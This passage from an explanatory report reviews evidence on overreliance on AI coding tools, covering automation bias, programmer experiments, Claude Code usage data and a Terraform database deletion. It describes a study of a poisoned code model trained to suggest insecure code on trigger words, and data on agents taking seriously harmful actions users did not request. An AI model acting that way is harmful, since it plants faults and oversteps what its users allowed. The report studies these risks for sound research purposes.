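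In the related trial, the language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. Their course had not taught them to recognise when the model was right, and the course in the other trial had not taught physicians to recognise reliably when it was wrong. Training that only made people more suspicious would lead them to accept fewer wrong answers but also to reject more correct ones.

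Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then asked them to rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Consulting the chatbot improved the rankings of 65 students and worsened those of 26. Both groups rated the chatbot's influence on their reasoning higher than the other 94 students did. Hayden and colleagues conclude that the students could not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful.

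These ratings are weak evidence for the conclusion, though it may be true. The students rated how much the chatbot had influenced them, not whether it had led them in the right direction. A student could accurately report that the chatbot had influenced her strongly even if it had misled her. Asking students how confident they were in their new ranking would have been a better test.

### Knowing about a bias and seeing it in oneself

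Someone can accept the research on automation bias and still assume that it describes other people. Psychologists call people's tendency to think they are less prone to biases than others the *bias blind spot*. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that neither intelligence nor a reflective style of thinking reduced it. If anything, people with higher cognitive ability had a larger blind spot. People without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases.

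If West and colleagues' finding carries over to automation, getting an engineer to admit that she is as likely as anyone to approve a bad change would not in itself make her less likely to do it. It may not carry over, because they studied classic errors of judgement, such as being swayed by how a question is worded, and nobody in their studies was supervising a machine. People make those errors while thinking about the problem, whereas someone who overrelies on a tool may not be thinking about it at all, so a reminder might help her more.

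Knowledge of AI may even make people overconfident. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues had people use an AI to solve logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants did better than people normally do on such problems, but overestimated how well they had done. Those who scored higher on a measure of AI literacy were more confident and judged their performance less accurately.

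This is a correlation, and it concerns how people rated their own results, not how often they accepted wrong answers. Someone can overestimate her score and still check carefully. But people decide when to stop checking by how well they think the work is going. If familiarity with AI makes them overestimate that, people who know a lot about these tools will stop too early, even if they check well until then. A similar effect may explain why, in some surveys, programmers who know the risks do not check correspondingly more.

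### How much each kind of awareness helps

The experiments by Skitka and the Berlin laboratory used tasks simple enough for the researchers to count every error, so the table can compare their results. In the first three rows, the comparison group was allowed to check the aid, and in the last three it was warned that the aid could fail.

| What people had | Type of error | Comparison group | With it | Reduction |
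|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order to check | Commission | 64% | 55% | 14%, not significant |
| An order and an explanation of the bias | Commission | 64% | 43% | 33% |
| An order and an explanation of the bias | Omission | about 31% | about 31% | None detected |
| Experience of missed alarms | Omission | 80% | 18% | 77% |
| Experience of missed alarms | Commission | about 74% | about 74% | None detected |
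| Experience of a wrong diagnosis | Commission | 20% | 5% | 78% |

The reductions are not strictly comparable, because the tasks differed and the Berlin groups were small. Still, encountering a failure cut errors of the same kind by about three-quarters, more than twice the effect of the best instruction. No intervention in the table reduced both kinds of error. The comparison groups, who knew only that the tool was fallible, made many errors of both kinds.

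Experience of failure can't fully explain the results, since the people in these experiments learned of the failures at once. In training, an experimenter told the students which alarms the aid had missed. The mammogram readers who used computer-aided detection had also worked with fallible software before, but nobody told them when it began to miss far more cancers.

A software team could try to reproduce the useful part of the Berlin training by planting faults in an agent's changes, then telling reviewers which ones they missed. The drill would need to cover many kinds of fault, including omissions the agent doesn't report. The team would also need to repeat it, because nobody has shown that the effect lasts longer than an afternoon.

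Engineers who have used coding agents for years have usually had some of this training by accident. That experience should protect them better than only reading about the risk would, but mainly against the kinds of failure they remember. A new model may fail in different ways.

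## Controlled experiments with programmers

Experiments with programmers provide the most direct evidence on who overrelies on AI coding tools, but most are small and few compare beginners with experts.

### Insecure suggestions

Security was an early worry. Perry and colleagues (2023) found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Those mistakes came from the assistant itself, whereas *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studied planted ones, using a model trained to suggest insecure code whenever a request contained certain ordinary words.

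The researchers recruited 30 professional developers from three companies, with an average of ten years' programming experience. Ten had a tool that generated code from a description, ten had an autocomplete tool, and ten had no AI. Each developer was given three small Python tasks: encrypting social security numbers, fetching student records from a database and looking up a website's address. The researchers told them to store the numbers securely, but did not reveal that the study was about security or that the tools were rigged. The table gives the share of developers whose finished code had each weakness.

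| Weakness | No AI | Autocomplete | Code generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key written into the code | 44% | 80% | 100% |
| Weak encryption mode | 11% | 30% | 80% |
| Users can insert database commands | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Users can insert operating system commands | 20% | 50% | 70% |

Even without AI, nine in ten developers left the database open to SQL injection attacks, so the generator did not make the results of that task worse. It led to less secure code on the other two tasks, where developers working without it often wrote secure code because they copied a good example from the web or happened to leave a safe setting unchanged.

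Twelve of the developers worked in security, and eight of those had an AI tool. Among developers using the generator, the planted weakness ended up in the security experts' code in 11 of 16 places (69%) and in the other developers' code in 22 of 24 (92%), by a count from the published results. Among those using autocomplete, the experts had the higher rate, with 9 of 16 (56%) compared with 4 of 24 (17%) for the others. Each tool was used by only four experts and six other developers, so neither gap means much by itself. Together, the results give no sign that working in security protected developers.

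The developers who did best with autocomplete had mostly taken their code from websites. They had not spotted the bad suggestions, and interviews afterwards showed that they knew little about secure coding. So people can avoid a tool's errors by using it less, and researchers who plant errors in the tool's suggestions but count only those in the finished code will mistake this for good judgement.

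The interviews with the security experts are more worrying. Most of them already knew about the kinds of attack involved, and some had even guessed that the tasks were about security. But many did not know the details of safe encryption, and they said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available. One explained, "I'm so rushed to finish the solution." Six of the eight who had an AI tool left the database open to SQL injection, one of the best-known attacks. The strongest evidence against the argument that experts resist overreliance would be experts letting through a fault they could have named. This evidence falls a little short of that, because people recognise a danger more easily once an interviewer has mentioned it.

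Oh and colleagues also found no significant correlation between years of experience and accepting the planted code on any task, though less experienced developers seemed to write slightly more secure code. With 20 people using the tools, a correlation would have had to exceed about 0.44 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from experience.

One developer protected herself by ignoring the generator for the website task, and she wrote secure code. She ignored it because she had noticed on an earlier task that she stopped considering other solutions if she started with the tool.

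### Checks that could not have found the fault

The developers in that experiment used a 2022-style assistant that offered snippets. Dissanayake and colleagues used an agent that edited the file itself, and they recorded what participants did to check its code. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of them, failed a visible test in two, and contained a silent defect in two. The instructions warned everyone that passing the tests did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

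In one task, the agent wrote a function to total a customer's charges, but the function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the example supplied with the task would not.

Participants did some check beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 attempts at a task with a silent defect, but they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40. This produced evidence of the defect in 35 attempts. Participants recognised what the evidence meant in 30 of those 35 and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28.

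In terms of the formula for faults caught, the participants checked 92% of the faulty output and fixed the fault in 43% of what they checked. A laboratory with eye-tracking glasses probably encourages more checking than ordinary work does, so the first figure is weak evidence about real teams. The second shows that even diligent people can check output and miss the fault. In five cases, participants had the evidence in front of them and did not take it in, like the students in Berlin.

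Participants who submitted faulty code rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of 43 cases, and the less skilled programmers were no less confident than the others. Participants spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they found the defect as on tasks where they missed it (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), though they must have spent some of that time fixing it.

Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how well their first three solutions had worked. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants checked no more often, but they targeted their checks better and understood the results better. This fits the Berlin finding that people learn from discovering what they missed, although practice could explain some of the improvement.

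Seeing the agent fail a visible test had a much shorter effect, if any. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after such a failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the difference could be partly luck. If the difference is real, one correct task was enough to end the effect of seeing a failure.

In another experiment, checking the AI's output was the task itself, so participants did not have to decide whether to do it. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, to judge assertions written by language models. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a result and raises an error if it is not. Some engineers hope that people can read a few assertions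 instead of all of an AI's code.

The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and rejected 49% of the incorrect ones. These rates give a score of 0.23 on the scale that Povyakalo and colleagues used for mammogram readers, where guessing scores 0. The programmers were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. One function was supposed to list the items that two lists had in common, and only 10% noticed that its assertion wrongly required duplicates.

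Half of the assertions were deliberately wrong. In ordinary work the share would be much lower, so programmers' rejections would be justified less often. If 5% were wrong and programmers judged them as they did in the experiment, only about one rejection in eleven would be justified. A programmer who kept finding that her objections were mistaken might sensibly stop making them.

Some of the assertions came with explanatory comments, which on average did not help. Comments that left out part of what the assertion did were worse than accurate ones, and people who read these incomplete comments were more confident than people who had no comment. An agent's summary that lists everything except the deleted ownership check would be incomplete in the same way.

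Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, expertise in Python, practice at writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. Participants had to be able to read Python, so none were complete beginners, and most had between one and ten years of experience. The experiment included no assertions written by people, so it shows that programmers are poor at this kind of checking but not that they defer to AI.

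### Reviewers who start from an AI's review

Programmers also use AI to find faults, and may then miss whatever it misses. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested this risk. The researchers planted 48 problems, ranging from duplicated code to real bugs, in small Java and Python programs. They recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. Each was asked to review one program alone, another starting from a ChatGPT review, and a third starting from a supposedly automatic review that in fact listed every planted problem. Not everyone finished all three, and the analysis covers 72 reviews.

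Reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review found a median of 50% of the planted problems, the same as those who worked alone, even though ChatGPT's review had already identified 42%. If they had kept those and found half of the rest, they would have reached about 71%. That figure is probably too high, because the problems ChatGPT missed were probably also harder for people. Even so, the reviewers seem to have added very little to what ChatGPT found.

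The lines that reviewers commented on help explain this result. Reviewers working alone commented on 484 different lines between them, while those who started from ChatGPT's review commented on 371, mostly near the lines it had mentioned. In one program, the code for converting numbers to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of 16. ChatGPT's review missed this bug, and a reviewer who stayed near its comments had little reason to check that code.

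A later paper, *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), summarises this experiment as showing that starting from an AI review is counterproductive. This overstates the result, because the reviewers found as many planted problems as they would have alone, found more minor ones, and took no longer. They made poor use of the AI review, but it did not harm their work, whereas the mammogram readers seemed to miss more cancers when the software had not marked them. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the human has finished, but they did not test that order.

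All the reviewers had industrial experience, so the experiment doesn't show how beginners would have done. Among these professionals, each extra year of experience was associated with slightly lower odds of finding a planted problem, but the estimate was not statistically significant. The results are compatible with ten extra years doing anything from cutting the odds by 45% to raising them by 30%. With a 30% increase in the odds, someone who would otherwise find half of the problems would find 57%. The true range is somewhat wider, because the analysis treats each reviewer's several results as independent. Still, a large benefit from seniority looks unlikely, at least on small programs that need no special knowledge.

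That analysis pools all three kinds of review, though, so it does not show whether ChatGPT's review influenced senior reviewers less than junior ones. To test this, the published analysis would have needed to compare how much the automated review narrowed each group's attention.

### Skill mattered in one experiment out of four

Of these four experiments, only the one with the agent found that better programmers caught more faults, and that result is uncertain because the sample was small. If each person attempted two tasks with silent defects, the percentages amount to two fixes in 12 attempts by beginners and eight in 14 by advanced programmers. The correlation between skill and success was 0.34, but with only 36 people, the true correlation could be almost anywhere between zero and 0.6.

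The experiments may disagree because they measured different things. Years of experience are a poor measure of ability, as Malouf's failed coding test suggests, whereas participants in the agent experiment rated their proficiency directly. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because Kaufman and Murali also asked about proficiency in Python and found no effect. The range of ability may matter more. The agent experiment included people who could write only simple scripts and would often be unable to follow the code at all, while the other experiments compared people who could all follow it reasonably well.

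If that is right, skill protects programmers up to a point, by letting them check the code, and further years of experience add much less protection. Familiarity with the specific kind of fault, which seemed to help pilots and radiologists, may add more. But the security experts were familiar with SQL injection, at least, and most of them still didn't apply that knowledge.

None of the four experiments is a good test of senior engineers supervising agents. The advanced programmers who worked with an agent were at most 35 years old. The experienced professionals reviewed small programs or used an assistant that was weak even for 2023. No participant reviewed an agent's change to a large system they had maintained for years, where a senior engineer's knowledge should help most.

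### Questioning the code and understanding it

A programmer has to doubt the code and then understand it before she can catch a fault. Several experiments measured doubt or understanding without counting missed faults.

Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025) describes a study of 19 students with programming experience, twelve of whom worked in pairs and seven with GitHub Copilot. Those with Copilot were more likely to accept suggestions without evaluating them, whereas the human partners asked each other critical questions. The researchers did not compare students by level of experience. Some of the difference may also be in what students said aloud, since they had a social reason to explain their doubts to a partner but not to Copilot.

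*To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that students who accepted an autocomplete tool's suggestions at a higher rate did worse on questions testing whether they were paying attention, and those who spent longer looking at suggestions did better. These are correlations, and weaker students may both accept more suggestions and understand less. This study also did not compare the students with experienced programmers.

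The largest of these studies, *More Code, Less Understanding?* by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, had 69 participants: 34 undergraduates, 13 master's students, eight researchers and 14 professional developers. Each completed one programming task with whatever AI tools they liked and another without AI, and had up to 75 minutes for each. They then answered questions about the code they had just produced, while looking at it. A language model wrote the questions, and the researchers removed the trivial and meaningless ones.

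With AI, the median participant completed 84% of the task, compared with 35% without it. The median participant answered 87.5% of the questions correctly with AI and 100% without it. After adjustment for the task and the person's background, AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly one to 11. That loss is small compared with the gain in finished work, which more than doubled. But the questions covered only code written minutes earlier, and understanding may fade faster when people didn't write the code themselves.

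All four groups did worse with AI, but the size of the drop varied widely. The undergraduates' median was 87% with AI and 88% without, while the master's students' median fell from 100% to 67%. The groups had different tasks, so these results don't show that AI harms advanced students more. Nearly all the master's students had to write or repair tests, and AI did so much of the test-writing that people who used it completed a median of 100% of that task. People may understand less of the work when the tool does more of it. If so, a professional who gives an agent an entire job would understand less of the result than a student who uses AI for a few lines, regardless of their relative skill.

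Professionals and researchers did the same tasks, but Martin-Lopez and colleagues did not test whether experience reduced the effect of AI. More experienced participants may have answered slightly more questions correctly overall, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Beginners may also not notice when they have failed to understand something. Prather and colleagues (2024) found that some novices who struggled while using AI overestimated how much they had understood. That fits the agent experiment, where the weaker programmers were as confident as the stronger ones.

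In the experiment reported in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI assistance increased the mental workload of people trying to understand Java code, at every level of experience. Those who knew Java better read more efficiently without AI, but the AI added as much to their workload as to anyone else's. The proposed explanation is that people using AI must still understand the code and must also compare it with what the AI tells them about it. Experts' ease in reading code should make checking easier for them, but this result casts some doubt on how much it helps.

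### Code that somebody else inherits

If programmers accept AI-written code that they don't fully understand, the next person might find it harder to change. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned new participants to extend one of the resulting programs without AI.

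The new participants took about as long, and wrote code of about the same quality, whether or not the original author had used AI. The original authors' median completion time was 31% shorter with AI, though this first-phase comparison was observational. The estimated time saving for habitual AI users was 56%.

This is reassuring about one possible harm of overreliance. The second group was not slowed down, as it would have been by messy or needlessly complicated code. But somebody could extend the invoice page for years without noticing a missing ownership check, because its absence wouldn't slow them down. The experiment also took place in late 2024, before agents were common, when people still put much of the code together themselves.

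Borg and colleagues found weak evidence that code written with AI was slightly healthier when the developer was a habitual AI user. Their score penalises features that make code hard to maintain, such as excessive complexity. Habitual users may differ from other developers in many ways, but this is still one of the few signs in these experiments that experience with AI tools improves code quality as well as speed.

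### Slower with AI and convinced of the opposite

The best-known experiment on expert programmers measured how long their work took. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR involving 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. They typically had more than a decade of engineering experience and had worked on their particular project for an average of five years.

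The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, which took two hours on average. A simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, an editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They could skip AI if they thought it wouldn't help. METR paid them $150 an hour. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including changes made after another developer's review.

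Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would reduce the time their jobs took by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. Jobs actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR also asked specialists in economics and in machine learning for predictions, and they expected time savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

This trial did not measure whether experts missed the AI's mistakes, though people often cite it as evidence that they rely too much on AI. The projects had high standards, other developers normally reviewed the changes, and Becker and colleagues write that merged changes rarely contain mistakes. The slowdown is also compatible with very good oversight, because somebody who read and corrected every line would have been slower than somebody who accepted everything.

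The developers misjudged the benefit of the AI. They were free not to use it on any task where it slowed them down, yet on average they used it in a way that made them slower. That is a failure of calibration, though it concerns when to use the tool rather than when to believe it. It also supports Bjarnason's doubt that people can assess these tools by trying them. The developers were skilled and knew the code deeply, and most had tens to hundreds of hours of practice with language models, but after doing the work they still thought the AI had made them faster. Only 44% had used Cursor before, so more practice with that tool might have helped.

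However, programmers who misjudge how AI affects their speed may still judge faults in the code accurately. They find out about a fault when a test fails or a colleague complains, but they never find out how long the same job would have taken without AI. The trial also had no group of less experienced programmers, so it cannot show whether experts misjudge the benefit more or less than beginners do.

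The slowdown result is now dated, because it comes from developers using early-2025 tools on projects they knew unusually well, and the strongest agents of late 2026 are far more capable. The gap between what the developers believed and what happened is more likely to last, because better tools do not help a programmer judge how long she would have taken without them.

### Developers who would not work without AI

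METR started a new experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. By February 2026 it covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For newly recruited developers the estimate was 4% less (confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to work without AI and so did not take part. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had avoided submitting some tasks for the same reason. Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for half of her tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If she submits only the rest, the experiment will show no speedup. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's view that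 AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how much.

The follow-up largely failed to measure speed, but it is more informative about dependence, because many of these developers were unwilling to work without AI, at least on some jobs. The returning developers were, as before, maintainers with long experience, so experience evidently does not prevent this sort of dependence.

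If an agent can do a tedious afternoon's work in twenty minutes, it is sensible to refuse to do it by hand for an experiment, and METR was paying less than in the first trial. The refusals also don't show how carefully these developers check the agent's work, or that anyone had lost the ability to work alone. To test that ability, METR would have needed them to do by hand the tasks they were holding back.

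## Usage records, repositories and incidents

In most experiments, programmers work on tasks that somebody else chose, and they know that researchers are watching. Records of ordinary work avoid both problems. But researchers didn't plant the faults in ordinary work, so they can rarely tell how many a programmer missed. These records are mostly evidence of how much programmers check, and are much weaker evidence of how well they check.

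### Approving less and interrupting more

The largest body of data on how supervision changes with practice comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In early 2026, users had to approve each action by default, such as running a command, but they could turn on automatic approval. They could also interrupt the agent while it worked.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users by how many sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping, with a median length of about 45 seconds.

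This could be growing complacency. Under the feedback loop that Parasuraman and Manzey describe, people would check an agent less as it keeps succeeding. Anthropic instead favours the explanation that experienced users have changed how they supervise. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

The rise in interruptions supports Anthropic's reading less strongly than it appears to. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing permission, but someone who approves actions automatically has to interrupt it. Suppose a new user gets five permission requests per turn and refuses 3% of them. She refuses at least one in about 14% of turns and interrupts in another few per cent. If she then switches to automatic approval and interrupts in 9% of turns, she interrupts more often but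 stops the agent less often overall.

Users also make many interruptions for reasons other than catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. If these proportions are the same for all users, interruptions to correct or inform the agent rose from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%. The Decoder concluded from the same data that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

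Automatic approval does not prove complacency either. A programmer can let the agent run without approving each action and still read every line of the result before merging it. Some users may simply have discovered the setting. Checking less can also be rational when a tool is reliable. Choosing between the two readings would require knowing how many harmful actions each group let through, which Anthropic's February data don't include.

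The number of sessions measures tool experience, not programming skill. An experienced programmer who has just installed her first agent would count as a new user, while a shop owner who cannot read code could have passed 750 sessions. The figures on automatic approval also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, five months before Anthropic published them. Reaching 750 sessions in that time requires about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to delegate from the start, so practice with the tool may not have caused all of the difference.

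### How much an approval is worth

Anthropic released newer figures in August, when it announced that an automated check would replace most permission requests. According to its announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the requests. They were not necessarily careless, since nearly all of the requests may have been harmless. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval. They also started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off.

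To find out how closely people read permission requests, Anthropic had a research vendor give coding work to 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

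The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated check, and it did not report results by programming skill. Still, the drop from 17% to 5% looks more like fading attention than missing knowledge, because people are unlikely to forget within an afternoon what a dangerous command looks like.

The February figures are less worrying if approving each step catches few dangerous commands, because users who stop doing it then lose little protection. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. But people may choose manual approval for their riskiest work, which would explain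 some of the gap.

The February pattern also predates a change to the product. Since August, new sessions on individual and team subscriptions have used the automated check unless the user or an administrator chose otherwise. Beginners therefore no longer start by approving every action.

### Skill in the usage data

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring skill. Claude read the transcripts of about 400,000 sessions and rated how expert each user seemed at the task, so a senior engineer asking about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner.

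Experts handed over more work at a time. Each of their instructions set off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for novices. Novices' sessions ended in "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

This supports Willison's view that AI tools amplify expertise, but it is poor evidence about overreliance. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had got what they wanted and there was firm evidence for it, such as passing tests or committed code. The rewritten invoice function would count, because every test passed even though the ownership check was missing.

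The ratings are also partly circular. Claude rated users' expertise partly by what they asked it to verify, so a user who asks for tests looks more expert and is also more likely to end up with the passing tests that count as success.

Anthropic found that, in sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%. A programming background seems to make little difference to whether the software appears to work. It may matter much more for hidden faults, which this measure cannot detect, so the result is no reason to trust code that nobody has read.

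Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago analysed how people use the agent in the code editor Cursor. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that people with 6.6 more years of work experience accepted the agent's code at a 6% higher rate, even after Sarkar controlled for role, sector and seniority. They may have trusted the agent more or got better code from it. LeadDev notes that more experienced coders were more likely to ask the agent for plans or explanations, which could well improve the code that follows.

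Organisations merged 39% more code per week once the agent became the default, and the share they reverted did not change significantly over the next six months. If programmers were accepting more changes out of carelessness, one might expect that share to rise. But the comparison was between organisations, so it doesn't show whether senior programmers' changes were reverted less often than junior programmers' changes. Some flaws, such as a missing ownership check, can also go unnoticed for longer than six months.

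### Who checks agents' changes to public projects

Public repositories give more detail about how programmers check code, because they record what happened to each proposed change. A programmer submits the change as a *pull request*, others may comment on it or revise it, and someone with permission merges or rejects it.

Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, analysed 9,427 closed pull requests from 1,391 GitHub projects, each involving one of four coding agents. The data end in August 2025. The researchers scored each of the 1,701 developers by the share of the project's pull requests they had written or reviewed, and called roughly the top fifth "core" developers and the rest "peripheral".

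| | Core | Peripheral |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests accepted | 72.8% | 72.3% |
| Median review comments, where there were any | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Accepted after a developer edited the agent's work | 28.3% | 23.5% |
| Merged without running any automated checks | 11.2% | 19.1% |
| Merged with all automated checks passed | 51.2% | 43.1% |

Core developers seem to have checked changes more carefully on every measure, though the differences are modest. They still accepted more than 70% of the agents' changes without editing them, and merged one in nine with no automated checks. Some of those changes needed neither edits nor checks, since 43% of core developers' accepted pull requests were for documentation or tests. A developer can also read a change closely and find nothing to edit, or ask the agent to make the correction. The editing figures are also uncertain, because they imply about 1,650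 edited pull requests, but the paper reports 4,339 elsewhere.

The study measures familiarity with a project more than general skill. A senior engineer who joined a project last month would count as peripheral. In the comparison of automated checks, the peripheral developers had merged the changes themselves. Their projects trusted them to do that, so few of them can have been beginners. These results fit the pattern among pilots and radiologists, who also seemed to benefit from familiarity with the particular problem.

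*Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (Asdaque, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences. The researchers divided 1,719 people who had submitted agents' work on GitHub into a more and a less experienced half, and compared 22,953 of their pull requests. Pull requests from the less experienced half changed 1.47 times as many files and received 4.52 times as many review comments. Their acceptance rate was 31% lower, and they took 5.16 times as long to resolve. The researchers conclude that less experienced people use agents to generate more code and leave reviewers to verify it.

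That would be overreliance by the author, with someone else bearing the consequences. This is plausible, but another explanation is that very active GitHub users often run the projects they contribute to and can merge their own changes without waiting for anybody. For routine maintenance, pull requests from the experienced half received an average of 0.13 comments and took 0.61 days to merge. A change merged within hours without comments may be excellent, or nobody may have read it. Asdaque and colleagues did not separate people who merged their own work from people who needed a reviewer's approval.

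Their measure of experience also has problems, some of which they acknowledge. They divided each person's total commits (saved sets of changes) by the age of the person's GitHub account. This could put an engineer with twenty years of work in a company's private systems in the less experienced half, and a newcomer whose agent commits code all day in the more experienced half.

Cynthia and colleagues treat more comments as a sign that core developers are diligent, while Asdaque and colleagues treat them as a sign that novices' work is poor. Both could be right, since careful reviewers and bad code can each lead to more comments. Neither team counted the faults that survived review, which would help settle the question.

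### Watching professionals work

Observers can see some of what repositories don't record, including whether anyone read the code. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 professionals with three to 25 years of experience use agents for 45 minutes each on tasks they chose themselves.

All 13 kept some control over the agent. Two had plans of at least 70 steps, for example, but never let it carry out more than six at once. How closely they read the code depended on the task. Nine people, all working in their own field, carefully reviewed every change. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, watched the agent's decisions and tested the results but did not necessarily read the code. The last participant wrote the code himself and used the agent for explanations. (The paper is inconsistent about whether one of the nine was in his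 own field.)

So these professionals read the least of the agents' code in the areas they knew least about. That can be a sensible use of time, because someone who is unlikely to recognise a fault gains little by reading. But in those areas they are also least able to judge the code by other means. Sorting people by years of experience would hide this pattern.

The observers' presence probably made people more careful, and Huang and colleagues did not count missed faults. Their finding that professionals supervise agents is therefore evidence of effort, but it does not establish what share of faults the professionals caught.

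Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, looked for missed faults in a less natural setting. They interviewed 15 professional engineers about security, then asked them to use an agent on one of three tasks: adding a page where users update their profiles, starting a new project, or fixing a file-upload function that mixed up different users' files. One engineer declined. They grouped the engineers by whether they started work before 2022, in 2022 or 2023, or later.

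None of the 14 mentioned security in their first instruction to the agent, although they had just been discussing it. Only two caught a security problem that the task description had not pointed out. One noticed that the profile page the agent wrote accepted any user number the browser sent, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. She had about a year and a half of professional experience and spotted the fault immediately. It is almost the same as the missing ownership check on the invoice page. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and it named a kind of attack he had not thought of.

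These two engineers came from different groups, and Bappy and colleagues conclude that experience did not reliably predict performance. But the study had little chance of showing that it did. Six of the 14 engineers had started before 2022, and even if both catches had come from those six, chance alone would produce that result about one time in six. Nobody in the study had more than five years of experience, so both groups were relatively junior.

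The missing instructions are more informative, because all 14 engineers left them out. Several could name common weaknesses in the interview but, minutes later, didn't ask the agent to avoid them. Like the security experts who let SQL injection through, they knew about a danger but didn't act on it. The low stakes may have contributed, as one participant said he was satisfied with the result for a study but wouldn't be in his job.

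### A Terraform teacher loses his database

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. He teaches Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a file recording what exists. On the night of 26 February 2026, he let Claude Code use Terraform to destroy his own course platform, including its database. Grigorev (2026), in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, explain how it happened:

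1. Grigorev wanted a second website to share infrastructure with the course platform, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent advised keeping the two separate, and he overruled it.
2. He was using a new laptop and had left Terraform's record on the old one. Terraform therefore found nothing in place and began creating everything again. He noticed that the list of new resources was far too long and stopped it.
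3. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates and leave the live system alone. Meanwhile, he copied the old record across from the other laptop.
4. The agent unpacked the old record into the folder it was working in, and he didn't notice. Terraform's record now described the live system.
5. The agent proposed deleting everything in the record with one command, which would be simpler than removing items one by one. Grigorev saw the proposal, thought it made sense and let it run.

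The command deleted two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the database, found a copy that he could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

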